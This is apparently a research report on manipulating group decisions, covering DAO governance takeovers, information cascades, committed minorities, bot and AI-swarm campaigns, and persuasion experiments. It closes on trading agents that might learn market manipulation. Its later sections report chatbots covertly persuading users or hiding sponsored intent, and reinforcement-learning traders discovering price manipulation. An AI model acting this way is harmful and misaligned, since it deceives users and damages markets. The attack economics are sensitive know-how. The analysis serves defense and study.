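In May 2023, an attacker deceived voters in the DAO that governs Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The attacker submitted a proposal that looked like a copy of one voters had already approved but contained a way to replace its code after the vote. The replacement code gave the attacker 1.2 million votes, more than everyone else combined. The attacker withdrew and sold some of the DAO's tokens, then used the fake votes to pass a proposal that returned control to the community.

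Compound's Proposal 289, in July 2024, was much more open. It would have moved about $24 million of the lending platform's tokens into an investment vault run by a group called the Golden Boys. Two similar proposals had failed, so opponents probably expected this one to fail too. Pahari and colleagues traced more than 680,000 tokens to the group's 29 wallets, about twice as many as people on Compound's forum suspected. About 82 percent of the votes in favor arrived in the last 34 minutes, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes.

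Compound's two-day timelock gave its members time to bargain. The Golden Boys gave up the vault in return for a plan to share some of Compound's income with token holders. Compound later gave a trusted group the power to veto proposals. The Golden Boys had hidden how many votes they had but not what they wanted, so their case is the easiest of the four to defend as a lawful use of the rules.

### BonkDAO in July 2026

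BonkDAO managed a treasury for BONK, a cryptocurrency on the Solana blockchain. Its quorum was 1 percent of the supply, or about 880 billion BONK, according to public records cited in QuillAudits' *BonkDAO $21.2M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (2026). It had no timelock, and payments needed no second approval.

On June 30, an anonymous wallet submitted a proposal to rebuild the DAO. Its public instructions included a transfer of 4.43 trillion BONK to a wallet that the proposer controlled. On July 4 and 5, another wallet bought and borrowed about 882 billion BONK, worth roughly $4.4 million. The vote closed on July 6 with 882.4 billion BONK in favor and 0.7 billion against, and the treasury, worth about $20 million, was transferred out in the same transaction.

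The attacker cleared the quorum by less than 0.3 percent. The votes against were worth only about $3,500, so almost the entire cost of the attack came from meeting the quorum. A higher BONK price would not have protected the treasury, because the treasury also consisted of BONK and held about five times as many tokens as the quorum required.

The net cost was much lower than $4.4 million. The Defiant's *BonkDAO Attacker Moves $19M Loot Into New 'BONK 2.0' DAO* reports that the voting wallet began selling $5.3 million of BONK about an hour after the transfer. Warminsky's *Attackers vote themselves $20 million in BONK cryptocurrency* reports that the price had fallen about 7 percent by that afternoon. If the attacker had bought every vote and sold at that discount, the loss would have been about $310,000. The Defiant also cites an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that the attacker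 bought $8 million of BONK and borrowed more. This estimate is hard to reconcile with the other figures, since the whole quorum was worth only about half of $8 million.

The attacker may never collect the full $20 million, because selling 5 percent of all BONK would push down the price. But even a tenth of the treasury would have more than covered the estimated loss on the votes. The attacker sent $188,000 to an exchange, then moved most of the rest to a wallet controlled by three keys. BonkDAO notified the police, and the exchanges Upbit and Kraken paused BONK withdrawals. About four days after the vote, nobody had been charged and no funds had been frozen, according to Rekt's *BonkDAO* (2026).

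The weakness was in BonkDAO's rules, which combined a 1 percent quorum with immediate payment. The software followed those rules correctly, so a programmer checking the code for mistakes would have found none.

### Small organizations with power over other people's money

A month before BonkDAO, an attacker took over Token of Power, which had only 16,384 tokens. The attacker got more than half of them, then proposed, passed and executed a decision in a single transaction. The decision created 10 billion new tokens, which the attacker exchanged in a trading pool for about $1.58 million of other cryptocurrency, according to BeInCrypto's *$1.58 Million Vanishes in Minutes* (2026). People who had supplied money to the pool bore the loss, and the attacker sent the proceeds through Tornado Cash, which made recovery harder.

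BarnBridge stopped work in 2023 during an investigation by the US securities regulator, but some former users never canceled the permission they had given its software to move their money. On July 15, 2026, an attacker used about $600 of voting tokens to pass what looked like a routine upgrade. The new software took about $777,000 from roughly 50 wallets, according to Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers*. Blockaid, a security firm that sells protection against such attacks, warned users about the old permissions. It counted at least seven takeovers between June 9 and August 6.

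In August, an attacker used about $951 of votes to drain $8.5 million from the lending project Term Labs, according to Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026). In September, another attack targeted Neutron, a blockchain that its developers had stopped expanding in June. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* reports that the attacker spent $20,200 to win a vote and gained control of two applications that held $9.5 million.

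| Target in 2026 | Cost of the votes | Amount taken | Taken per dollar of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonkDAO, July | $4.4 million | $20 million | $4.50 |
| BarnBridge, July | $600 | $777,000 | $1,300 |
| Term Labs, August | $951 | $8.5 million | $8,900 |
| Neutron, September | $20,200 | $1.8 million | $90 |

BonkDAO lost the most, but its votes were by far the most expensive relative to the loss. A token's price depends on what traders hope to gain from it, so an abandoned organization's tokens may cost almost nothing even though their votes may still control other people's money.

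Neutron's losses stopped at $1.8 million because its operators halted the blockchain. Operators of the linked Cosmos Hub halted theirs too, for about 24 hours, and moved some of the attacker's tokens to a wallet they controlled. This worked, but it shut out every user for a day and showed that a few companies could take tokens from a wallet without its owner's consent.

The wave continued in late October, when an attacker took control of Hifi Finance with a last-minute vote. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026) reports that about $1 million moved and that the attacker then created 25 million more voting tokens. Hifi was one of the six DAOs where, in 2024, a single holder could have outvoted all the delegates. The new tokens form a reinforcing loop, as the fake votes did at Tornado Cash. An attacker who narrowly wins one vote can create enough votes to win all the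 later ones, so the original holders can't reverse the takeover just by voting in greater numbers next time.

### Theft or a lawful vote

Some people in the industry thought BonkDAO's attacker had simply won. Phil Fogel, co-founder of a cryptocurrency risk management company, called the attack a hostile takeover of something "trading below its liquidation value" (Castro, 2026, *Exploit or Just Lax Governance?*). The lawyer Gabriel Shapiro argued that voting power bought on the open market was easier to justify than much of the voting power in cryptocurrency, which insiders often receive when a project starts.

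Another lawyer, Patrick Quinn, told Castro that the losers could still sue for fraud, theft or unjust enrichment. If a company's majority shareholder voted to pay all its cash to themselves, a court would almost certainly cancel the payment, even if the vote count was correct. But a claim of self-dealing requires a duty to the other owners, and it is less clear that a stranger who buys a DAO's tokens has that duty.

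Deception therefore matters, and the false descriptions at Beanstalk and Tornado Cash are strong grounds for calling those attacks fraud. BonkDAO's attacker showed the transfer openly, but presented it as a reform and promised supporters rewards that never came. At BarnBridge, the money belonged to individual users who had agreed to let one program move it, and the attacker replaced that program, which is closer to theft than to a dispute between owners. Token of Power's attacker also took outsiders' money, by flooding a trading pool with newly created tokens.

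US courts have given victims limited help. In 2022, Avraham Eisenberg drained the trading platform Mango Markets by manipulating a token's price, then publicly called this a profitable trading strategy. A jury convicted him, but in 2025 a judge threw out the verdict, partly because prosecutors had not proved that he made a false statement to the platform. A defendant who bought a DAO vote without lying to its voters could make a similar argument, although Eisenberg's case did not involve a bought vote.

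### Defenses and their costs

The cheapest attacks use votes that the attacker holds for only a moment. A DAO can stop these by counting only the votes each holder had at an earlier date, since a flash loan can't supply tokens in an earlier transaction. This would have stopped the Beanstalk attack in the form it took, but not the BonkDAO attack, because that attacker was willing to hold the tokens until the vote closed. Feichtinger and colleagues also warn that where holders must assign their tokens to a delegate before voting begins, a very short delay leaves those who haven't done so unable to help vote down an attack.

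The same rule helped save the assets of Indexed Finance, a largely abandoned investment DAO. In November 2023, its members narrowly voted down a takeover proposal. Six days later, a second attacker arrived with more tokens than the defenders could match. But the members had already started voting on a plan to lock the assets away forever, which would execute before the attacker's proposal, and the attacker had bought the tokens too late to vote on it. Since nobody wanted the assets destroyed, the two sides negotiated, and the attacker withdrew in exchange for about $10,000. The DAO then handed control to a group of former contributors.

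#### Quorums and timelocks

Raising the quorum makes a takeover more expensive, but it would have to rise a great deal to deter an attacker who can resell the tokens. BonkDAO's treasury was about 5 percent of the token supply, so with a quorum above that, the votes would have cost more than the treasury was worth. However, an attacker who loses only 10 percent when reselling the tokens would be deterred only by a quorum of about 50 percent. The quorum needed in practice would be lower, because buying that many tokens would drive up the price, but it would probably still be far above the 5 percent of tokens that usually vote.

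A quorum high enough to deter attackers can also stop a DAO from deciding anything. In October 2026, the members of Abracadabra, a cryptocurrency lender, closed the project only on their second attempt, after cutting the quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million. Those 300 million tokens were worth about $26,000, according to *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026).

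A timelock gives people time to react, much as a trading halt does, but it helps only if they can use that time. At Compound, they could bargain. In other DAOs, users may be able to withdraw their own money before a decision takes effect, but they can't save the treasury unless somebody has the power to cancel the decision. Pahari and colleagues found that nine of the DAOs that vote on the blockchain had no timelock, while the rest had timelocks of one to three days. Timelocks also delay legitimate decisions, which can be dangerous for a lending platform that has to change its rules while prices are crashing.

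A DAO can also guard against last-minute votes like those at Compound. Lido, which manages cryptocurrency deposits, accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day of voting. Other DAOs extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches the quorum late. These rules have few drawbacks besides delay, but only four of the 48 DAOs had one.

#### Veto councils

Vetoes have the best record against bought votes. Pahari and colleagues identified ten attacks in which somebody acquired tokens to win a vote. Five failed, all in cases where a trusted person or group could block the proposal. The incidents come from news reports and similar sources, which probably miss many failed attempts, so they can't be used to estimate how often vetoes work. A veto also requires somebody to be paying attention. Yuan Finance's vetoer let a malicious proposal through.

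The drawback of a veto is that it centralizes control. At Venus, a lending platform, the vetoer canceled a proposal that had won most of the votes. This protected the treasury from a takeover, but a vetoer could also block an honest majority.

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which lets people use readable names instead of long cryptocurrency addresses, has tried to limit this danger. Since July 2024, any four of eight council members have been able to cancel a proposal, but they can't make or change one. Their power was due to expire after two years unless the DAO renewed it. ENS's *Renewal of the Security Council* also requires that no four members live under the same legal jurisdiction, so no single government can force the council to act. Four members can still block a proposal that thousands of token holders support.

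#### Monitoring and the right to leave

In early 2026, an attacker proposed replacing two of the programs behind hyUSD, a token on the Reserve platform that had been dormant for more than a year. The takeover would have given the attacker about $80,000 plus the tokens others had staked on hyUSD. Monitoring software alerted Reserve's developers as soon as the proposal appeared. They warned token holders, who gathered enough votes to outweigh the attacker, and the attacker left within 24 hours.

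This account comes from *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) by Hypernative, which sold Reserve the software. The comparison with BonkDAO is still useful, because its proposal was public for six days and few people noticed. Monitoring costs money and produces false alarms. Small abandoned DAOs need it most but are the least likely to have anyone to pay for it or respond to alerts.

The right to leave protects members who lose a vote. At NounsDAO, an art project, members can move to a new organization and take their share of the treasury with them if enough others join. More than half did so in 2023, taking about $27 million. An attacker would then be left mostly with their own share, and tokens should not trade far below their share of the treasury. But traders can buy cheap tokens just to cash them in, as some did at NounsDAO, and departures leave the remaining members with less to spend.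 Leaving also takes time, and a lending platform is much harder to divide than cash.

A DAO can also limit what a single vote can do. If BonkDAO had allowed each proposal to spend only 5 percent of the treasury, the July vote would have moved about $1 million. The attacker could have tried again, but members would have known about the first theft. Such a cap would also prevent an honest majority from making a large payment quickly.

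## Information cascades and committed minorities

A DAO's software counts votes, so an attacker has to buy or borrow real ones. Most crowds have no such count, and people choosing a restaurant, a song or a news story often look at what others have picked. An attacker may be able to mislead them with a few fake choices.

An information cascade occurs when people choosing in sequence follow earlier choices and disregard what they privately know. Unlike in a bank run, the benefit of a choice doesn't depend on how many others make it. A diner who follows the crowd into a restaurant would enjoy the food just as much if the place were empty, but takes the crowd as a sign that the food is good.

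### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even if everyone reasons perfectly. In its model, people choose in turn between two options, A and B, which are equally likely to be the better one. Each person gets a private hint, which in this example is right 70 percent of the time. They also see the earlier choices, but not the hints behind them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin.

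Suppose that A is better. The first person follows their hint, so the second can work out what it was. If the second person's own hint agrees, they make the same choice. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and they flip a coin. There are three possible results:

- Both choose A, with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595.
- Both choose B, with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195.
- They choose differently, with probability 0.21.

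If the first two people both choose B, the third person also chooses B, even with a hint for A. Two choices of B are 0.595/0.195 ≈ 3.05 times as likely if B is better, whereas a hint for A is only 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 times as likely if A is better. Since the third person would choose B with either hint, the fourth learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision, as does everyone after them.

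If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh. The chance of eventually ending in a wrong cascade is therefore

0.195 / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.247

A cascade almost always starts quickly. The chance that ten people choose without starting one is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04 percent. Watching others helps people surprisingly little, because about a quarter of cascades are wrong. A person in a cascade is right 75 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a person alone. If 11 people told each other their hints, the majority would be right 92 percent of the time.

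Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model in the same year. In his example, 100 people choose between two restaurants, A and B, and everyone starts with a slight reason to prefer A. Ninety-nine of them have hints that B is better, but the person with the one hint for A happens to choose first. The second person's hint cancels the first person's, which leaves the slight preference for A. Everyone ends up eating there.

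Both results depend on people having only a few options. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 paper by Lee, in which people who can choose from a continuous range, such as how much to invest, generally reach the right answer because each choice reveals more of what they know. Prices help too, because when early buyers push up the price of a share, the next investor has less reason to copy them. Romano reports in *Informational cascades in financial economics* that flexible prices seem to inhibit herding in experiments.

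### Planting the first choices

An attacker who wants B to win can plant two people who choose it first. If everyone believes these choices are real, the third person chooses B regardless of their own hint, and the chance of a wrong cascade rises from 25 percent to 100 percent. One planted choice raises it to about 74 percent.

The planted choices have to come early. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that once a cascade is running, people ignore anyone who goes against it, so choices planted then would have no effect.

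The fake choices also have to be believable. If the third person thinks there is more than about a 9.5 percent chance that both early choices are fake, they do better to follow their own hint. A little suspicion therefore stops this attack, but it also makes people ignore honest choices that would have helped them.

A wrong cascade is easy to break because it is based on little evidence. After two choices of B, a credible public statement in favor of A is enough to make people use their own hints again, even if such statements are right only 57 percent of the time. If they are right 88 percent of the time, everyone switches to A at once. This holds whether ten people or ten million have already chosen B, because those who ignored their hints added no information. A bank run is much harder to stop with a public statement, because the withdrawals themselves damage the bank.

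### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in 1997. They used two urns, one holding two light balls and one dark ball, the other holding one light and two dark, and secretly picked one of them. Six students took turns drawing a ball privately, putting it back, and announcing which urn they thought it came from, and they earned money if they were right. In 56 rounds, the earlier guesses should have led a student to follow them even after a contrary draw. Cascades formed in 41 of those rounds, and some settled on the wrong urn.

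Later experiments suggest that real cascades are weaker than the theory implies. When Jacob Goeree and colleagues had 20 or 40 people guess in turn, cascades kept forming and collapsing, and they switched from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 such experiments and found that people followed others against their own information less than half the time when doing so would have served them better. In the example above, the third person's odds in favor of following are only about 1.3 to 1, so many people would probably trust their own hint. An attacker would need more than two planted choices and could not be sure of success.

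### Songs and upvotes

People usually choose songs by taste, so there is no correct choice for them to infer from hints. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download those they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to eight separate "worlds", where they could also see their own world's download count for each song.

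In the worlds with visible counts, the hits were bigger and harder to predict. One song that ranked 26th among people who chose independently came first in one world and 40th in another. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of popularity. But quality still mattered, because the best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well.

The experiment in *Leading the Herd Astray*, a 2008 follow-up by Salganik and Watts, was closer to an attack. They inverted the true popularity ranking for some of their 12,207 participants, so the least popular songs appeared at the top. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, perhaps because the songs at the top were worse. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen.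 If enough people ignore the ranking and choose the better option, its share grows, which gives the next people more reason to choose it.

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tried a much smaller push on a real news site in 2013. They randomly gave each of 101,281 newly posted comments one upvote, one downvote or no vote. The first person to see an upvoted comment was 32 percent more likely to upvote it too, and its final score was 25 percent higher on average. The fake downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. The effect of the upvotes was clear for comments on politics but not for those on economics.

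These experiments provide good evidence that a false early lead can last. But the effect is limited, since a 25 percent higher score is far from the total conformity of the cascade model. People also lose almost nothing by misjudging a song or a comment, and they may resist a false lead more when a choice matters to them.

### How a committed minority overturns a convention

A committed minority can also change a crowd's behavior by keeping to one position whatever the others do. This works best where strategic complementarity is strong, as in Granovetter's riot or the choice of which side of the road to drive on.

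In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned 10 cents if the two names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. Then people working for the researchers began to use the same alternative name in every round.

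In the five groups where this committed minority made up 21 percent or less, the old name survived, and on average 6 percent of the others were using the new one at the end. In the five groups where the minority made up between 25 and 31 percent, most of the others adopted the new name. One pair of groups had opposite results although their minorities differed by only one person.

The researchers explain the jump with a simple model in which people use whichever name they have heard most often in their last 12 meetings. At first, they hear the new name only from the minority. If the minority is 15 percent of the group, the chance of hearing the new name in at least 7 of 12 meetings is about 0.07 percent. If it is 25 percent, the chance is about 1.4 percent, roughly 20 times as high. Each person who switches makes others slightly more likely to hear the new name and switch too, so above the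 threshold the change keeps spreading.

#### How far the 25 percent figure travels

Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25 percent as universal, and their own model gives very different numbers when its assumptions change:

| Assumption in the model | Minority needed |
|---|---|
| People remember 12 meetings | About 24% |
| People remember 4 meetings | Just over 10% |
| People remember 100 meetings | 40% |
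| The new name pays twice as much as the old one | Below 10% |
| Each person only ever meets the same 10 others | Slightly above 20% |

The share a minority needs varies even more in other models. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* reports simulations in which nothing spreads if the minority is below 19 percent and change comes quickly above 25 percent. Between those levels, the speed of change depends on how many people like to try new things. In groups of language models, the share needed depends on which convention the minority must replace, according to *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024).

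Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, collected estimates of the critical mass needed to change a convention, ranging from 0.3 percent, for changes in English and Spanish usage, to 40 percent, for women in leadership. They then simulated conversations about two competing names among 327 people, using records of who met whom at a French high school. A single committed person could convert everyone, but only if the others were reluctant to give up either name completely. When the others always settled on one name as soon as they agreed, the lone person made no progress. Reluctance helps the minority because people who have heard its name keep it in their vocabulary and pass it on.

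An attacker therefore cannot conclude from numbers alone that a quarter is enough. The names in the experiment also meant nothing to participants. Centola and colleagues expect emotional attachment to raise the threshold, and a political party's supporters would not change sides just because a quarter of the people they met disagreed.

### Making a minority look like a majority

Members of Centola's groups did not know how big their group was and could judge the new name's popularity only by how often they met it. On a website, an attacker can fake that popularity with bots (accounts controlled by a program) instead of recruiting a quarter of a large population. In a forum of 1,000 people, 334 bots that post as often as everyone else would write a quarter of the messages. If readers count messages and don't notice who wrote them, 34 bots that post ten times as often would be enough.

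Centola and colleagues give the example of China's "50 Cent Party", people whom the government encourages to post anonymously on social media to celebrate the nation and distract from complaints. Its existence is good evidence that governments think such posts work, though it only weakly suggests that the posts do work.

The pattern of who sees whom can mislead people even if every account is real. Suppose a group has 12 reds and 12 blues, and everybody sees five others and is seen by five. All 12 reds and 8 of the blues see three reds and two blues, while the other 4 blues see only blues. Reds and blues are seen equally often, in 60 of the 120 views each, but 20 of the 24 people think red is ahead.

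In a 2019 paper, Alexander Stewart and colleagues called this information gerrymandering and tested it in a voting game with 2,520 people. Players earned the most if their own party won, but everyone lost out if neither side reached a large majority, so players had reason to switch to whichever side seemed to be winning. Arranging who could see whom tilted the results toward one of two equal parties. A few well-placed bots that never changed their votes could do the same. When both parties had this kind of help, the group deadlocked more often.

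The game gave people a strong reason to join the winning side, which voters in a secret ballot mostly lack. An attacker on a real platform would also have to know the network and find a way to change it. Gerrymandering is a more plausible concern where people need to back a winner, such as when donors choose among candidates in a primary.

### Why most attempts go nowhere

Researchers also use "cascade" for a chain of reposts, even when no one is ignoring private information. Sharad Goel, Duncan Watts and Daniel Goldstein studied seven online settings in 2012, from messaging to games, and found that the vast majority of these chains ended with the person who started them or that person's direct contacts. Even in the largest chains, it was often the case that most people got the content directly from a few dominant accounts.

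It is also hard to predict which posts will spread. In a 2016 study of Twitter, Travis Martin and colleagues' best models explained less than half of the variation in how far posts spread, even with data on the content, the users and their past success. Eytan Bakshy and colleagues had earlier studied 74 million Twitter posts and concluded that marketers should target many ordinary users instead of betting on one influential person. An attacker can similarly try thousands of messages and promote the few that catch on.

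A chain's size is easier to predict once the chain has started. Justin Cheng and colleagues used the early reposts of Facebook photos to predict whether each photo's total reposts would double, and were correct about 80 percent of the time. This helps platforms more than attackers, because a platform can see every chain as it grows and slow the ones that look dangerous.

### AI swarms as a forecast

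AI could make it much cheaper to run many convincing accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) warns of groups of AI agents that have lasting identities, coordinate while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses with little human oversight. The main danger it describes for a crowd is fabricated consensus, in which people change their opinions to match many seemingly independent voices that agree.

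Platforms have usually caught fake accounts by looking for similar behavior, such as identical posts at the same moment. A swarm could avoid this by giving every account its own style and schedule. It could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work, which would partly make up for how hard cascades are to predict.

Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional. Their main example of an earlier campaign is from 2016, when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its posts, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues blame this partly on the limits of human staff, which AI could remove. But most people never saw the posts, and automating the writing would not by itself change that.

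*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) lists 112 British examples of AI-made falsehoods. Of these, 71 concerned politics, and they most often used fake video or audio of well-known politicians. The list does not show whether this material changes anyone's mind.

### What AI persuasion has achieved so far

In experiments with willing participants, AI persuasion has large effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with an AI system changed British adults' political opinions 41 to 52 percent more than reading a short message did. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was also more persuasive than human experts, including elite debaters. Tadepalli puts its advantage at about 5 points on policy issues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*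 (2026).

In the best test of covert persuasion so far, it was far less effective than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot for eight weeks that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these also had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved support for the policy by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points.

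Attention probably explains much of the difference. Someone who agrees to discuss a policy will hear many arguments about it, but someone who wants help with a recipe will not. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also counts attention among the bottlenecks, though he thinks changing a view someone already holds is harder still. He cites an estimate that traditional methods cost $100 per persuaded voter. AI persuasion is only moderately cheaper, at $48 to $75 including the cost of reaching people.

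Hiding a message's purpose can also make it less persuasive. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), shoppers chose among products, a random fifth of which were sponsored. They picked a sponsored product 22 percent of the time with an ordinary search page and more than half the time with a chatbot that actively promoted those products. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intent, the rate fell to 41 percent, still almost twice that of the search page. Covert selling therefore worked better than covert politics, perhaps because most people care less about which product they choose than about politics.

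A 1-point change could still matter, because among a million users of a biased chatbot it would correspond to about 10,000 people changing their minds, enough to decide some elections. The eight-week experiment tested a single assistant, so it is weak evidence about a swarm that imitates a crowd. The closest evidence on swarms comes from the studies of fake upvotes and false song rankings, which had moderate effects on choices that people cared little about. Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion has not appeared in the real world at all. That is a fair challenge to the more alarming forecasts, although a 1-point effect would be very hard to detect in opinion polls.

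An AI's effect on what people share may matter more for cascades than its effect on what they believe. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI system that argued for or against it. The AI could both raise and lower belief in the theory. But when participants then wrote mock social media posts, conversations against the theory changed the posts a great deal, while conversations in favor changed them little. If this holds outside the laboratory, people misled by an AI may not pass the falsehood on.

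### Which defenses work

#### Hiding early counts

In the cascade model, an easy defense is to hide the first choices until enough people have chosen. Suppose a site hides the first 11 choices and then publishes the total. If all 11 are honest, the majority is right 92 percent of the time. If an attacker planted two of them, the majority is still right about 73 percent of the time, whereas two visible planted choices would have made a cascade toward the wrong option certain. The drawback is that the first 11 people can't learn from each other's choices.

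The music experiment supports this, since choices were much more consistent when people could not see the counts. Reddit has let moderators hide the scores of new comments since 2013. Hiding scores protects only against copying, so an attacker with enough fake accounts could still control the total when it appears.

#### Limits on forwarding

A forwarding limit lowers the average number of new chats that a message reaches from each chat. Suppose users forward a message from 6 percent of the chats that receive it, each time to as many others as the app allows. With a limit of 20, each chat leads to 1.2 more on average, so the message keeps spreading. With a limit of 5, each leads to 0.3 more, and the message dies out.

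WhatsApp limited forwarding to five chats at a time in India in 2018, after rumors about child kidnappers had led mobs to kill people, and extended the limit worldwide the next year. In April 2020, it restricted messages that had already passed through five or more forwards to one chat at a time. The company reported a 70 percent drop in such messages, but this figure measures forwarding, not belief. In simulations using data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, the five-chat limit delayed messages considerably but could not stop the most contagious ones. A person could still reach up to 1,280 people by forwarding a message to five groups of 256 members.

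#### Labels

Labeling text as AI-generated seems to do little to make it less persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages changed opinions by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels. It is reasonable to be persuaded in both cases, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it.

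In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues tested, while a plain AI label had only a small effect. In the shopping experiment, though, more than half of the people who knew that the chatbot would promote certain products still chose one of them. A malicious operator would not give this warning, so platforms would have to detect the persuasive intent themselves.

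Labels from fact-checkers have worked better. A review by Cameron Martel and David Rand found that the labels reduced both belief in false headlines and willingness to share them by about a quarter. But fact-checkers can label only a small share of what people post, and readers may take a missing label as a sign that a story is true.

#### Removing accounts

Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Stefan McCabe and colleagues found that less misinformation then circulated, even among users who had followed the removed accounts and stayed on the platform. The attack itself may have changed what people posted, so the removals may not explain the whole decline. Most of the removed accounts also belonged to real people, and there is less evidence that removing coordinated fake accounts works. Platforms publish how many fake accounts they take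 down, but if a campaign has no measurable effect on opinion, as in 2016, removing it will have no measurable effect either.

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to search continuously for coordinated accounts and let outsiders audit the results. They admit that real grassroots movements can also look coordinated, so careless detection would silence them. They also suggest small subscription fees. At $5 each, the 334 fake accounts in the forum example would cost $1,670, which might deter a prankster but not a government. Requiring stronger proof that an account belongs to a real person would make attacks more expensive, but at some risk to dissidents who need to stay anonymous.

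#### Prompt correction

Correction has the most support from theory and experiments. One credible public statement can break a cascade in the model, and Costello and colleagues found that a later correction reversed the belief their AI had created. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers can attach corrective notes to misleading posts. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a note cut further reposts by nearly half, but the reduction over a post's lifetime was much smaller because most reposts came before the note appeared.

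A correction also has to come from someone whom people believe, so a bank's denial of a rumor about itself may not be enough.

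## Can an AI agent learn to cause instability by itself?

In the attacks described so far, people chose the target, even when they used AI to reach it. A trading program might also learn to cause instability without anyone asking it to. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) raises the possibility that advanced trading models could learn that they profit more during market stress and then act to make stress more likely. The Bank presents this as a scenario and reports no cases of it.

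For an AI agent to learn to cause instability by itself, four things would have to be true at once. The agent would have to profit from instability and be able to move the market. It would have to discover that it could profit this way before losing so much money that its owner switched it off. And both the firm's own controls and the authorities would have to fail to stop it in time.

Profiting from instability is probably the easiest of these. Some traders earn more when prices swing widely, and anyone who has bet on a fall gains from a crash. Suppose an agent makes $1 million on an ordinary day and $20 million on a day of market stress, and one day in 100 is stressful. If it could raise that to two days in 100, it would gain an average of 0.01 × $19 million, or $190,000 a day. An agent that pursues only profit would cause the extra stress if doing so cost less than $190,000 a day, because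 its goal ignores everyone else's losses.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward the actions that earned more. Q-learning, a simple version, keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, and it experiments less as training goes on. Programmers choose the reward but not the strategy, so a program rewarded for profit may settle on an illegal strategy.

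Early experiments gave the programs a lot of help. In 2016, Enrique Martínez-Miranda and colleagues built a simulation that included fake orders among the available actions, so their program only had to learn when fake orders were profitable, given trading costs and penalties. In 2020, Takanobu Mizuta's algorithm, which repeatedly selected and recombined the best strategies, found a way to profit by manipulating simulated traders who follow trends. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes another simulation in which a learning trader whose only goal was profit discovered how to use fake orders, as long as it could place and cancel orders.

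### Two markets that a program could manipulate

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, asked whether a program could find a manipulation from limited data. In their simulated market, an order of size v changes the price by

θ · sign(v) · |v|^δ

plus random noise, where θ sets the strength of the effect. The trader also pays a temporary extra cost that grows with the size of the order. If δ = 1, an order ten times as large moves the price ten times as far. The study set δ to 0.1, so ten orders of one share move the price by 10θ in total, but one order of ten shares moves it by only about 1.26θ. This mismatch lets a trader start and finish with no shares and still make money on average. With δ = 1 and the study's other settings, every such round trip would lose money on average.

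The learning program practiced for 500 rounds without knowing the formula. A rival method knew the formula but had to estimate its numbers from 500 or 5,000 sample orders. The table shows each method's average profit per round, in units of 0.0001, at three levels of random price movement:

| Volatility | Learning program | Formula with 500 samples | Formula with 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 5 | −1,071 | 13 |
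| 0.0030 | 5 | −2,562 | 1 |
| 0.0168 | 11, too noisy to distinguish from zero | −5,942 | −4,082 |

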